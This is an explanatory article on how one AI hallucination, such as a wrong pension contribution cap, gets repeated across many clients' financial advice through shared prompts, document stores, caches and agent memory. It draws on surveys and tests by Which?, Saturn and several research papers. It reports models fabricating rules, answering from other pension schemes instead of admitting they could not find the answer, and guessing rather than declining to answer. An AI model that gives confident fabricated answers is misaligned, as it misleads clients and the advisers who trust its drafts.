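# Repeated AI errors in advice: how one undetected mistake harms many clients, and how to find it early

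## AI advice and the repeated error

A language model is a program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and so do many of the tools that financial advisers now use to write up meetings, draft letters and prepare plans. The text reads well whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its sources. For example, a tool might make a false statement by putting last year's tax threshold into this year's plan. It might also write in a meeting summary that the client is comfortable with high risk, when the client never mentioned risk. That statement may be true, but nothing in the meeting supports it.

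*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists ways AI errors can play out in finance: a customer gets wrong information, a model misreads a policy term, or a firm makes a decision that it cannot back with evidence. Error rates vary widely between models and between kinds of question. For a firm that advises thousands of people, it matters both how often errors occur and whether they are all different or all the same. An adviser who gets a rule wrong in one letter has only that letter to correct, but a drafting tool that gets the rule wrong can send the same false sentence to every client the rule applies to until somebody notices.

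### Who takes financial advice from AI

Some people get AI advice by asking a chatbot themselves. Others get it from a firm whose staff use AI to prepare the advice, and these clients may not know that AI was used.

The best recent figures on the first route come from Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), an online survey of 5,026 UK adults with a bank account. The FCA commissioned it for the Mills Review, and it ran in April 2026. Of the 92% who did at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension, 16% used AI to help with at least one, or about 15% of all the adults surveyed. Of these users, 72% had AI summarise or simplify information, and 24% uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements. 61% also asked it to suggest what they should do, which is close to what an adviser does. Among people who had shopped for a financial product in the past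 year, use was highest where the decision was hard. Around a third of those looking at pensions or investments used AI, as did nearly half of the small group seeking debt advice.

About 26% of all respondents considered tools like ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice. The survey question was about reliability, although Mills reports the result as the share who trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. Yonder found that the share was 57% among people who had already used AI for their finances. Of those who used AI when choosing investments, 78% compared the answer with other information and 18% followed the suggestion (respondents could give more than one answer). Comparing helps protect against a false answer if the second source does not contain the same mistake.

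The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying them within a year. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, and 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports Gallup's finding that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it, but no more than three in ten adults in the United States or Canada had even some confidence in AI's financial expertise.

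A person who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer has no formal route to redress in the UK, and only 40% of Yonder's respondents knew this. Among those who used AI for their own finances, 41% wrongly believed that they could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service or that the provider would have to consider their complaint fairly. Debt advisers told Mills about people who arrived with incorrect information from a general-purpose AI service and needed steering back to a safer course. Mills adds that misinformation can keep influencing a person's decisions even after someone has corrected it. Investment advisers see a milder version of this problem. *Advisers see clients arrive with AI-generated plans* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that clients have begun to bring AI-written plans to meetings and to use AI to check their advisers' recommendations.

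Three surveys show AI use rising among advice firms, but their estimates range from 41% to 74%. Jones (2026), in *Adviser AI use surges 46% since 2025*, reports that 41% of advice professionals use AI, from a survey by the software supplier Dynamic Planner. Baxter, in *Adviser AI usage more than doubles in last year*, reports 60% from the consultancy The Lang Cat, up from 29% a year earlier. Financial Reporter's *AI usage in advice firms rises to 74% in one year* gives 74%, from a survey of 209 professionals by another supplier, intelliflo. The level is uncertain because the surveys reached different people and two of the three come from companies that sell software to advisers.

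How firms use AI matters more here than how many use it. An AI that only takes notes can do harm, but one that drafts advice can pass a false rule directly to a client. Fidelity Adviser Solutions' *AI adoption accelerates across advice firms* (2026) found that 40% of UK advisers worked at a firm using or implementing AI for suitability assessment and reporting, up from 11% a year earlier. This work involves deciding whether a recommendation fits a client and explaining why. Fidelity runs a platform for advisers and has an interest in the subject, and "implementing" may include many trials. *Advisors want more client time. Is AI actually giving it to them?* (Williams, 2026), however, describes a survey by Vanguard and Escalent in which advisers still used AI mostly for administrative tasks like meeting notes. Professional Paraplanner's *Use of AI more than doubles among advisers* reports that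 advisers surveyed by The Lang Cat rated their comfort with AI-generated recommendations in client-facing advice at an average of 4.1 out of 10.

### The steps of an advice workflow

A workflow is the sequence of steps, by software and people, that turns a client's data into advice. In a typical advice firm it begins with the fact-find, in which the adviser collects the client's income, debts, pensions, family circumstances and aims, and assesses how much loss the client could bear. Someone then researches the options and projects how the client's money might grow or run out. In many firms this person is a paraplanner, a specialist who does technical work for the adviser. The adviser decides what to recommend, and the firm sends the client a suitability letter explaining the recommendation and why it suits them. A reviewer may check the file before or after the letter goes out. Once the client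 agrees, the firm carries out the transactions, and a year later the adviser opens the same file to check whether the plan still suits the client.

AI can be used at almost any of these points. Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels, from a human who uses AI as a tool to a human who only watches it act. Summarising fact-finds and drafting suitability letters are on the lowest level. A repeated error does not require an autonomous system, because whatever the adviser leaves unchanged in an AI draft becomes the advice.

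In the FCA's *Understanding financial advice market*, which is based mainly on a 2025 survey of more than 4,100 firms, British firms reported reviewing around 30% of files for initial and replacement advice and around 20% for ongoing advice. Most letters therefore go out with no check beyond the adviser's own reading. The same survey found that 88% of retail clients receive ongoing advice, so a false statement that enters a file this year may well still be there, looking like established fact, at next year's review.

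### Ten different slips, or one slip ten times

A tired adviser who writes up a hundred files in a month might make ten mistakes. One letter has a wrong date of birth, another leaves out a small pension, and a third overstates a fund's charge. Each mistake affects one client, and they don't all push the advice in the same direction. A colleague who finds the wrong date of birth learns that the adviser was careless that month, but learns little about where the other nine mistakes are.

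Now suppose that a drafting tool writes the same hundred files and also gets ten wrong, but makes the same mistake in each. Ten clients have a particular kind of pension, and the tool misdescribes the tax on it every time. The harm then all runs in one direction and falls on one kind of client. The ten letters are also consistent with one another, so a reader who compares two of them finds nothing odd. However, anyone who recognises the mistake in one letter knows what to look for in the others, which is not true of the tired adviser's files.

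The adviser's slips are random errors, which vary from one answer to the next, so asking again often gives a different result. The tool's slip is a systematic error, which recurs in the same form whenever the same kind of question comes up. Language models produce both. Mills warns that they may answer similar questions differently when the wording, context or settings change, which is a difficulty for firms that must treat customers consistently. But a consistent tool can still be wrong, and if a firm makes its tool perfectly consistent, any mistake left in it will recur whenever the same kind of question comes up.

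A repeated error is one false claim, rule or calculation that appears in the advice given to many clients. Systematic errors are the most obvious source, but a random error can also become repeated. If a model gives a wrong answer once, by chance, and an employee pastes it into the firm's standard letter, every later client gets it. The error can also start with something other than a hallucination, such as an outdated tax rate in a spreadsheet. All these cases involve a shared component, meaning anything used for many clients, such as a prompt (the standing instructions a firm gives its tool), a template, a store of reference documents, a saved answer or the model itself.

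A human adviser who has misunderstood a pension rule will also explain it wrongly to everyone who asks, year after year. But the FCA puts the typical adviser at 150 clients, which roughly limits how many people one adviser's mistake can reach. A tool that a whole firm shares has no such limit, and a model that many firms share can spread the same mistake to all of them. Mills raises a similar concern about the whole market, where reliance on similar models and data could create common points of failure.

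The detection delay, the time between the first client being affected and the discovery of the error, also matters. A long delay in finding a random slip affects only one person, but a repeated error keeps affecting more people until someone discovers it.

### Three meanings of "compounding"

People who write about AI errors often say that the errors compound. "Compound" can mean three different things, and each requires a different calculation.

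An error can grow through the steps of a single task. Suppose a tool transcribes a client's planned retirement age as 57 instead of 67. The summary repeats the mistake, the projection adds ten years of retirement spending, and the letter recommends saving far more than necessary. Longer tasks also have more steps that can go wrong. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole task is right with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. Real steps are seldom independent, since a later step may catch an earlier mistake or build on it without any sign of doubt.

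The second sense is copying, where the same error reaches one client after another. If an error reaches five new clients a week, it has reached fifty after ten weeks and a hundred after twenty. This growth is linear, and each client's loss is independent of the others', so strictly speaking nothing compounds.

A client's loss can also grow over the years. Suppose bad advice leaves a pension £1,000 short today. If the money would have earned 5% a year, the shortfall after twenty years is £1,000 × 1.05^20, or about £2,650. The shortfall grows even if the firm corrects its letters the next day, unless someone also compensates the client in full.

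Each problem needs a different remedy. Checks between steps address an error that carries through a workflow, but they do little about one repeated across clients if every check relies on the same false rule. Finding the error early limits how many clients it reaches. Only correction and compensation deal with a loss that is already growing. In the worst case, all three problems occur together, when a misreading early in a workflow puts a false rule in hundreds of letters and each client's loss grows for decades.

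### An invented firm

An example with fixed numbers helps keep these quantities distinct. The firm and its figures are invented.

The firm produces 200 financial plans a week with an AI drafting tool. If every client gets one plan a year, it has about 10,000 clients and, at the FCA's figure of 150 clients per adviser, nearly 70 advisers. That would make it a large firm, since the FCA's threshold is 50 advisers. Large firms make up only 1% of the market but advise on half of all client assets. In the 2025 survey, they were also the most likely to say they would use AI in their advice processes, at 52% compared with 14% of small firms.

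The tool misstates one pension rule, for example the UK rule that sharply lowers the cap on tax-relieved pension contributions once a person has started to draw a flexible income from a pension. The tool gives the ordinary, higher cap instead. A client who relies on that figure may pay in too much and owe tax on the excess. The rule matters to the 3% of the firm's clients who have begun to draw on a pension and are still paying into one, and the tool mentions it only in their plans. So the false sentence appears in about six of the 200 plans produced each week, and the rest are sound.

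Pensions are a natural place for such a mistake, since retirement is the main objective of 69% of advice firms' clients in the FCA's survey. The affected letters are as well written as the rest, and because they are spread across the firm, each adviser sees only four or five a year.

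## Why a model gives the same wrong answer again

The invented firm's tool gives the wrong pension cap in all six affected letters each week. At each step, a language model gives every candidate word a probability, and the software around it draws one at random using those probabilities. If one wrong answer has most of the probability, most letters will repeat it. Suppose the wrong cap has a probability of 95% and the right one 5%. Ten letters will then all contain the wrong cap with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and in most other cases only one letter will be right. If the model spread its probability over twenty different wrong figures instead, the ten letters would disagree, and anyone who compared a few of them would notice.

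Many tools let a firm reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so a guess that would have varied each time becomes the same wrong answer for everyone who asks the question in the same words.

### Gaps in the training data

A model first learns from a huge body of text, in a stage that developers call pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this stage would produce errors even if every document in it were true. Their proof links writing to an easier task, which is to sort true statements from false ones. Any model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly, and the authors prove that

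error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/W − δ

V is the number of valid answers to a question, and W is the number of wrong ones. A birthday has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, so V/W is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities at the threshold differ from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small.

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Someone who has memorised a thousand birthdays still cannot work out the next one. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a minimum error rate for such facts, roughly equal to the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The main pension rules appear on thousands of web pages, but the exit charge on an old policy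 may appear on one page or none.

Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. For a model that is 80% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it would do better to abstain.

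Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The mathematical minimum applies to models that have only been pretrained, not to finished products. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

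The argument explains why models guess, but a model's guess can change each time it is asked. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Gaps in training data therefore tend to produce random errors, since no one wrong date has much more support than another. The exception is a gap with an obvious default. If most pension schemes in the training text have the same retirement age, a model will probably give that age every time it is asked about a scheme it has no information on. The invented firm's error seems to be of this kind, because the ordinary cap appears in far more text than the special one.

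### Old rules and foreign rules

When a rule changes after a model is trained, the training text still contains the old rule, perhaps thousands of times. The model then puts most of its probability on the old rule, so the error is systematic. In an advice firm, the error starts when the new rule takes effect, often on the first day of the tax year, and from then on it affects every client to whom the rule applies.

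In 2026, the UK consumer organisation Which? found such errors when it put 15 common money questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. Copilot and AI Overviews both quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. These tools can search the web, so the old information may have come from old pages rather than from training.

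In the same test, researchers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini gave the American answer, that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years. The models probably made this error because there is more American than British text on the subject. If so, they will repeat it whenever a question leaves out the country.

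Which? scored the answers on accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. Overall scores ranged from 60% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 68% for Gemini. Google objected that 15 queries were too few to be representative. OpenAI said its own tests, with search on, gave different results.

Kalai and colleagues note that training text also contains mistakes, which models can reproduce. A misconception that many websites share is especially likely to become a systematic error, because the model was trained on the same false statement many times.

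### The wrong document

Many tools search a document store or the web for relevant passages and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval. Retrieval can correct an out-of-date rule, but only if the search returns the right page.

When a model searches the live web, its errors can be random. In Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, ChatGPT gave different information, from varying sources, each time the writer repeated a savings question. A firm's own document store changes less, so the same question will usually bring up the same document. If that document is an old fact sheet, the model will repeat the same false statement until someone removes the sheet.

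The layout of a page can have the same effect. Pensions Age's *AI tools repeatedly give wrong answers on pensions, research finds* describes tests by Quietroom, a consultancy that helps pension schemes communicate with their members. Quietroom asked OpenAI's Operator, a program that carries out tasks on websites, to work out when a member who had left a scheme could retire. The relevant text was in boxes that expand when clicked. Operator could not read it properly and gave a wrong answer.

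Quietroom also asked ChatGPT and Google simple questions after checking that the answers were on the schemes' websites. Across various sites, the tools repeatedly failed to find the answers and, instead of saying so, made up answers from other schemes' content. In some cases, an AI tool answered from a different scheme with the same initials. Pensions Age gives no error rates, and Quietroom has an interest in clearer writing, the remedy it recommends. But hidden text and shared initials stay the same from one visitor to the next, so other members who asked these questions would probably have received wrong answers too.

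### A missing condition

Many financial rules apply only to some people. An answer that leaves out that condition is still right for most clients, and a reader who has mostly met those clients will see nothing wrong with it.

Which? found examples in an earlier, broader test in September 2025, which put 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. When asked about slow broadband, ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Meta AI all failed to mention that only some providers have signed a voluntary code on speeds. AI Overviews and Meta AI also claimed that customers could leave any contract without a penalty.

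The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, checked models' answers to more than 22,000 questions about public services against the government's website. An answer from one model, Qwen3-32B, directed a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without establishing the charity's legal form, which determines both the return and the deadline. The researchers also found that accuracy fell when they made models answer more concisely. A firm that instructs its tool to keep letters short could therefore introduce errors into many of them at once.

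A model tends to leave out the same exception repeatedly when the usual statement of the rule omits it, as the invented firm's tool does with the pension cap. Omissions are probably more random in a long answer with a dozen points, because the model may drop a different point each time.

### Miscalculation

Slips in single steps of a long calculation tend to be random, but a wrong method causes errors every time it is used. If a tool always deducts a charge before adding growth when it should deduct it afterwards, every client's projection is wrong by a different amount. Because the amounts differ, the shared cause is harder to notice than it would be if the same wrong sentence appeared in each client's advice.

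A model can also give varying answers to the same question without ever getting it right. Kalai and colleagues describe ten trials in which DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, although the word has one D. They attribute the error mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

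A firm can use a calculator or spreadsheet for its arithmetic, which removes the random slips. But a wrong formula in the spreadsheet will cause the same error every time it is used.

### A client's false premise

Some errors start with a mistake in the question. The September 2025 Which? test included questions with deliberate mistakes. One asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", but the annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings or investment account, was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

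Meta AI had the lowest overall score of the six tools, at 55%, and Perplexity had the highest, at 71%. ChatGPT scored 64% and Copilot 68%, yet both missed a mistake that Meta AI caught. A tool's overall score is therefore a poor guide to which errors it will make. Which? reviewed only one answer from each tool to each question, so the test cannot show whether ChatGPT would have missed the mistake a second time.

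More evidence on false premises comes from programming, where people rely on packages, ready-made software that they add to their own. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 prompts with false premises, some of which named packages that do not exist. Eleven of the prompts drew false answers from every model, and ten drew none. Differences between prompts explained 34% of the variation in whether a model answered falsely, far more than would be expected by chance. Two thirds of the false answers contained no hedge.

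This kind of error is thus largely systematic, but it occurs only when a client supplies the premise. If the misconception is common, many clients will supply it, and a tool that accepts it from one will probably accept it from the others.

### Saturn's test of 18 models

The most detailed recent figures on UK money questions come from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). The company tested 18 models in free and paid versions of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It asked each model 121 questions, on subjects from debt and student loans to pensions and inheritance tax, and ran every question five times. The overall rate covers 17 models, because Saturn left out one that its maker had retired. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, gives the main results:

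| Models and questions | Answers wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|
| All questions, 17 current models | 57% |
| Easiest questions (general knowledge, no calculation) | 46% |
| Hard questions (interacting tax rules, precise figures) | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Worst free model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 82% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5 with reasoning) | 39% |
| Best model, hard questions only | 67% |

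Some models failed 99% of the hard questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so one that got all the tax right but left out a warning failed. The largest group of failures, 37.1%, were answers that were incomplete in ways the other categories did not cover. Another 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline. Only 6.1% of failures involved fabricated rules, and 2.3% involved out-of-date guidance. Since 57% of answers failed, about 3.5% of all answers had a fabricated rule and 1.3% had outdated guidance. Both rates are far below 57%, but at those rates a firm that sends out 200 plans a week would still send about seven with a fabricated rule and two or three with outdated guidance.

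金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Financial Times*'s coverage, describes an answer in which Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension tax rule incorrectly. A person who followed it could have faced a £17,500 tax bill. In another answer, a model invented a rule that student loan borrowers can stop repaying if they move abroad. Some models missed tax changes that were about to take effect.

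Saturn sells AI tools to more than 750 advice firms, so poor results for general chatbots help its business. AI companies have released newer models since the test, and these may do better.

The most useful figure for repeated errors would be the share of questions a model failed in all five runs, but Randall reports averages. An average failure rate of 57% could come from a model that always fails the same 57% of questions or from one that fails every question a little more than half the time. The figure for hard questions narrows the possibilities. A failure rate of 88% means an average of 4.4 failures in five runs, which is possible only if the models failed at least about 40% of hard questions every time. But a model that fails a question five times may not be repeating one error. Under this marking, it could leave out a deadline in one run and misstate a tax rate in the next.

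### How often the same error returns

Some of the clearest measurements of repeated errors come from programming, where models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist and researchers can check every name against an official list. For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. Nearly 20% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The team then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and reran them ten times each. Help Net Security's *Package hallucination* reports that 43% of the invented names came back in all ten runs, while 39% did not come back.

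That leaves 18% in between, so most of the errors either came back every time or never came back. If every invented name had had a 50% chance of returning each time, only about one in a thousand would have appeared all ten times.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the same thing for general knowledge. They gave models questions from a science collection and a trivia collection. Whenever a model's most probable answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers with the randomness on. They called an error self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine models, larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Some error detectors look for disagreement between repeated answers, so they miss self-consistent errors. These errors were also often particular to one model. Only 9.6% of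 those made by one mid-sized model also appeared consistently in a larger model from another developer.

Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause of self-consistent errors, but they did not establish the cause. All nine models date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

Some evidence, however, suggests that newer models repeat their errors less often. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) compared invented packages in older conversations, mostly with GPT-3.5, with those that newer models produced. The newer models invented fewer, and most of the invented names appeared only once. But the comparison was across different prompts, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would invent the same name again for the same prompt. That situation is closer to that of a firm whose tool fills in one kind of letter hundreds of times.

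*Same Person, Different Advice* (Nandi, 2026) measured how much financial recommendations vary. Seven models from five providers suggested a share of stocks for 800 real household profiles. Asking the same question twice moved the suggested share by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing only the client's stated attitude to risk moved it by 24 to 35 points on average. Nandi was not testing for errors, but a model that gives such consistent advice will also repeat any errors in it.

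The cause can be small. In one experiment, Nandi added a note telling the models, correctly, that people's answers about risk are unreliable. The models then suggested a stock share of 22% instead of 4% for clients who were unwilling to take any risk. A firm that put a similar sentence in its standing prompt could push all its most cautious clients toward stocks.

### Whether hallucination rates have fallen

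Rates of invented packages have fallen on several measures, but not evenly. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the method of Spracklen and colleagues with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. A conference summary from OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security organisation, gives the new rates as 4.62% to 6.10%. The original study found 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. Most of the improvement is at the worse end of the range, and the lowest new rate is only slightly below the earlier commercial rate. Small models can still do very badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), nearly half of the packages that the small open model Qwen-1.5b recommended did not exist.

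金融界 reports that newer models generally did better than older ones in Saturn's finance test. The two Which? tests cannot show a trend. Most tools scored lower in 2026 than in September 2025, but the later test used different questions, all about money, and different marking criteria.

A model that knows more is not necessarily more likely to decline to answer when it doesn't know. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of questions correctly on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, a record at the time. According to the website Live in the Future, when the model did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues would expect this behaviour from scoring that rewards guesses.

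A lower error rate can also leave a larger share of systematic errors. Suppose a firm's tool makes 100 errors a month, 30 of them systematic, and an upgrade removes 50 of the random ones. The total halves, but the systematic share doubles from 30% to 60%. If the pattern that Tan and colleagues found holds for newer models, advice firms will see fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of them will repeat from client to client.

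## How one error passes through a firm's workflow

One of the six clients whose plans the invented firm gets wrong each week is 58, earns £90,000 and hopes to retire at 67. Last year she took taxable income from one of her pensions, and she still pays into another. In the 2025–26 tax year the ordinary cap on tax-relieved contributions was £60,000, but for someone in her position it was £10,000. She wants to pay in £25,000 a year. A careful adviser would tell her that this is £15,000 over her cap and that, at a 40% tax rate, she would owe £6,000 a year on the excess.

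The firm produces her plan in six steps. The error starts at the second, and most of the later steps work correctly.

### One client's plan, step by step

In the first step, the tool receives the notes of her meeting and a statement from each pension provider, and uses them to fill in a form with her age, income, pensions and contributions. One field records whether she has drawn flexible income from a pension, and the tool correctly enters "yes". If it had missed this, later steps would have had no basis for applying the lower cap, so the adviser should confirm this field with her.

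A language model can also repeat a misreading. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) examines how file formats affect workflows that use language models. If a format regularly disrupts the model's reading, running the task three times and taking the majority answer reproduces the mistake. Converting documents to a more stable format before the model reads them cut these errors by 18% to 49% on average, depending on the measure. If a pension provider sends every statement in one awkward layout, the model could misread all its customers' statements in the same way.

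Next, the tool searches the firm's document store for the contribution cap and finds a fact sheet on the ordinary cap. The lower cap that applies to her is on a different sheet, about drawing a pension, which the search ranks too low to include. The retrieved passage is accurate, so a colleague who compared it with the official guidance would find no mistake. To stop the error here, the search would have to use the data from the first step, so that "has drawn flexible income" brings up the second sheet.

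The model then drafts a recommendation from her data, the passage, and the firm's prompt and template. It recommends paying in £25,000 a year, "well within your annual limit of £60,000". This is the first false statement about her and the easiest to catch, because her status and the proposed contribution are now in the same place. A few lines of ordinary software could block any plan to contribute more than £10,000 for a client who has drawn flexible income, but somebody has to think of that rule in advance.

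In the fourth step, software takes the £25,000 and projects her pension at 67, with full tax relief on every payment. The arithmetic is right, so repeating it gives the same result. The projection would be safer if the software took the cap from its own table of rules instead of from the draft. Bloomberg Tax describes the same problem in company tax, where one wrong assumption can pass through several calculations into financial disclosures before anyone notices. It sells AI tools as the remedy and gives no figures on how often this happens.

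The letter combines the recommendation and the projection. The false cap appears in one paragraph and a chart based on it appears a few pages later, so a reader who compares the two finds that they agree. The adviser could still stop the error by remembering that this client has drawn on a pension, but people often miss such things when a letter is fluent and consistent.

Rewriting can also remove a safeguard, such as a note in the draft to check whether the lower cap applies. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds, even frontier models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, through sparse but severe errors. An advice letter seldom goes through 20 rounds, and newer models may do better, but losing just the sentence about the cap would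 still remove the safeguard.

Finally, the firm files the letter. A year later, the tool reads the file to prepare the client's annual review and picks up the £60,000 cap as part of her record. The firm could prevent this by storing facts about the client separately from statements of the law, and by looking up the law again each time.

From the fourth step on, any check that only compares a document with the one before it will miss the error, because both are based on the same cap. A check can catch the error only if it goes back to her status and the official rule.

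### How shared components copy the error

The other clients with her status get the same false cap because the firm uses the same search, prompt and store for all of them. Some firms also use agents, models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as search and may keep a memory from one task to the next. How far an error spreads, and what remains after someone corrects it, depends on the component.

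| Shared component | Clients it reaches | What remains after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or template | Everyone whose letter uses it | Letters already sent |
| Document store | Everyone whose question brings up the faulty document | Other documents that repeat it |
| Saved answers | Everyone who asks a similar question | Saved copies, until someone clears them |
| An agent's memory | Everyone whose case the agent handles | Work done under the false rule, and new rules drawn from that work |
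| Past plans used as examples | Everyone whose case resembles the old one | Later plans modelled on it |

An error spreads most directly through a standing prompt. If an employee adds the ordinary cap to the prompt so the tool doesn't have to search for it, every later letter that mentions a cap may contain the ordinary one, even when a search would have found the right sheet.

A document store can take in new documents that repeat an old error. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies this process in simulated networks of agents. The researchers planted false claims, which could spread through messages, private memories and articles that other agents later found by search. An error could spread in a similar way at a firm that adds its finished letters to its document store.

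Reusing saved answers reduces the cost of running a model. *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025) describes an exact-match cache, which stores a response and returns it when someone enters identical text. A semantic cache also reuses responses for questions with a similar meaning. It turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with those of earlier questions, and returns an old answer without running the model if the match is close enough.

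A semantic cache reuses saved answers for similar questions, so it can give one client an answer that was right only for another. Suppose a client who has never touched his pension asks how much he can pay in, and the tool correctly answers £60,000. The 58-year-old then asks almost the same question and gets the same figure, which is wrong for him. This is called a false hit, and *MemBoost* (2026) notes that it directly harms correctness. In a test for *MeanCache* (2024), the open-source cache GPTCache made 54 false hits on questions that should all have gone to the model, while a design that took account of the conversation's context made three. For pension questions, the relevant context includes the client's file, so a firm could limit saved answers to questions that don't depend on that file.

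An error saved in an agent's long-term memory can keep affecting its replies after the conversation has moved on. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 144 conversations and inserted either a right or a wrong answer at one point in each. They let the error enter the agent's memory, the user's next question, both or neither. Its influence generally faded over later rounds, but lasted longer when it entered through memory. Sometimes the error disappeared from ordinary replies but came back when the researchers asked about it directly. Correcting the questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. The results shown are for two small models, so the percentages may not apply to commercial products.

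Deleting a false rule from an agent's memory may not stop the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent that learns rules from its own work can reproduce an error. Suppose an agent stores the rule "clients may pay in up to £60,000" and drafts fifty plans under it before someone deletes the rule. The agent then reviews its past plans for lessons and infers the same rule again.

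Their remedy is to keep the records of past work but discard each inferred rule after the task. On simulated household, shopping and science tasks, this design succeeded more often than a memory of stored rules with all three models they tested. Errors can still return through the records. The evidence that rules reproduce in this way is also indirect, since it rests on associations between earlier and later rules.

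An agent's stored memories also go out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports a manual review of 75 wrong answers from agents with long-term memory. Faulty recommendations came from outdated or partly retrieved preferences. An agent that remembers last year's tax thresholds could make the same kind of mistake each April.

A firm may also show its tool a few past plans as examples of good work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents follow such examples, which helps when the examples are sound. But an error in an example can pass to the new task, and the result may then become an example itself. When the researchers added errors to the starting memory of a driving agent, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. Tools usually choose examples by similarity, so the 58-year-old's plan is most likely to come up for the clients the false cap can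 harm, those who are still working and have begun to draw on a pension.

### How a false statement gains authority

An adviser can easily see that the text on their screen is a draft. Once the firm files it, it has a letterhead, a date and an adviser's name, and nothing shows that a model wrote the sentence about the cap. Bloomberg Tax warns that people can mistake invented citations in internal documents for real legal authority. Wang and colleagues point out that stored records preserve what happened but are not proof that it was correct.

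Filing the letter can also defeat a useful safeguard: checking each statement in a new letter against the documents the model used. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which contradict the outside world, from faithfulness errors, which contradict the supplied documents or have no support in them. If last year's letter is among those documents, repeating its false £60,000 cap in a new letter is a factuality error but not a faithfulness error, so the check misses it.

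The number of copies adds to the effect. At six letters a week, the store gains about 300 letters with the wrong cap in a year, but it has only one fact sheet with the right cap. An employee who looks up how the firm has treated similar clients will find the wrong cap in almost every case.

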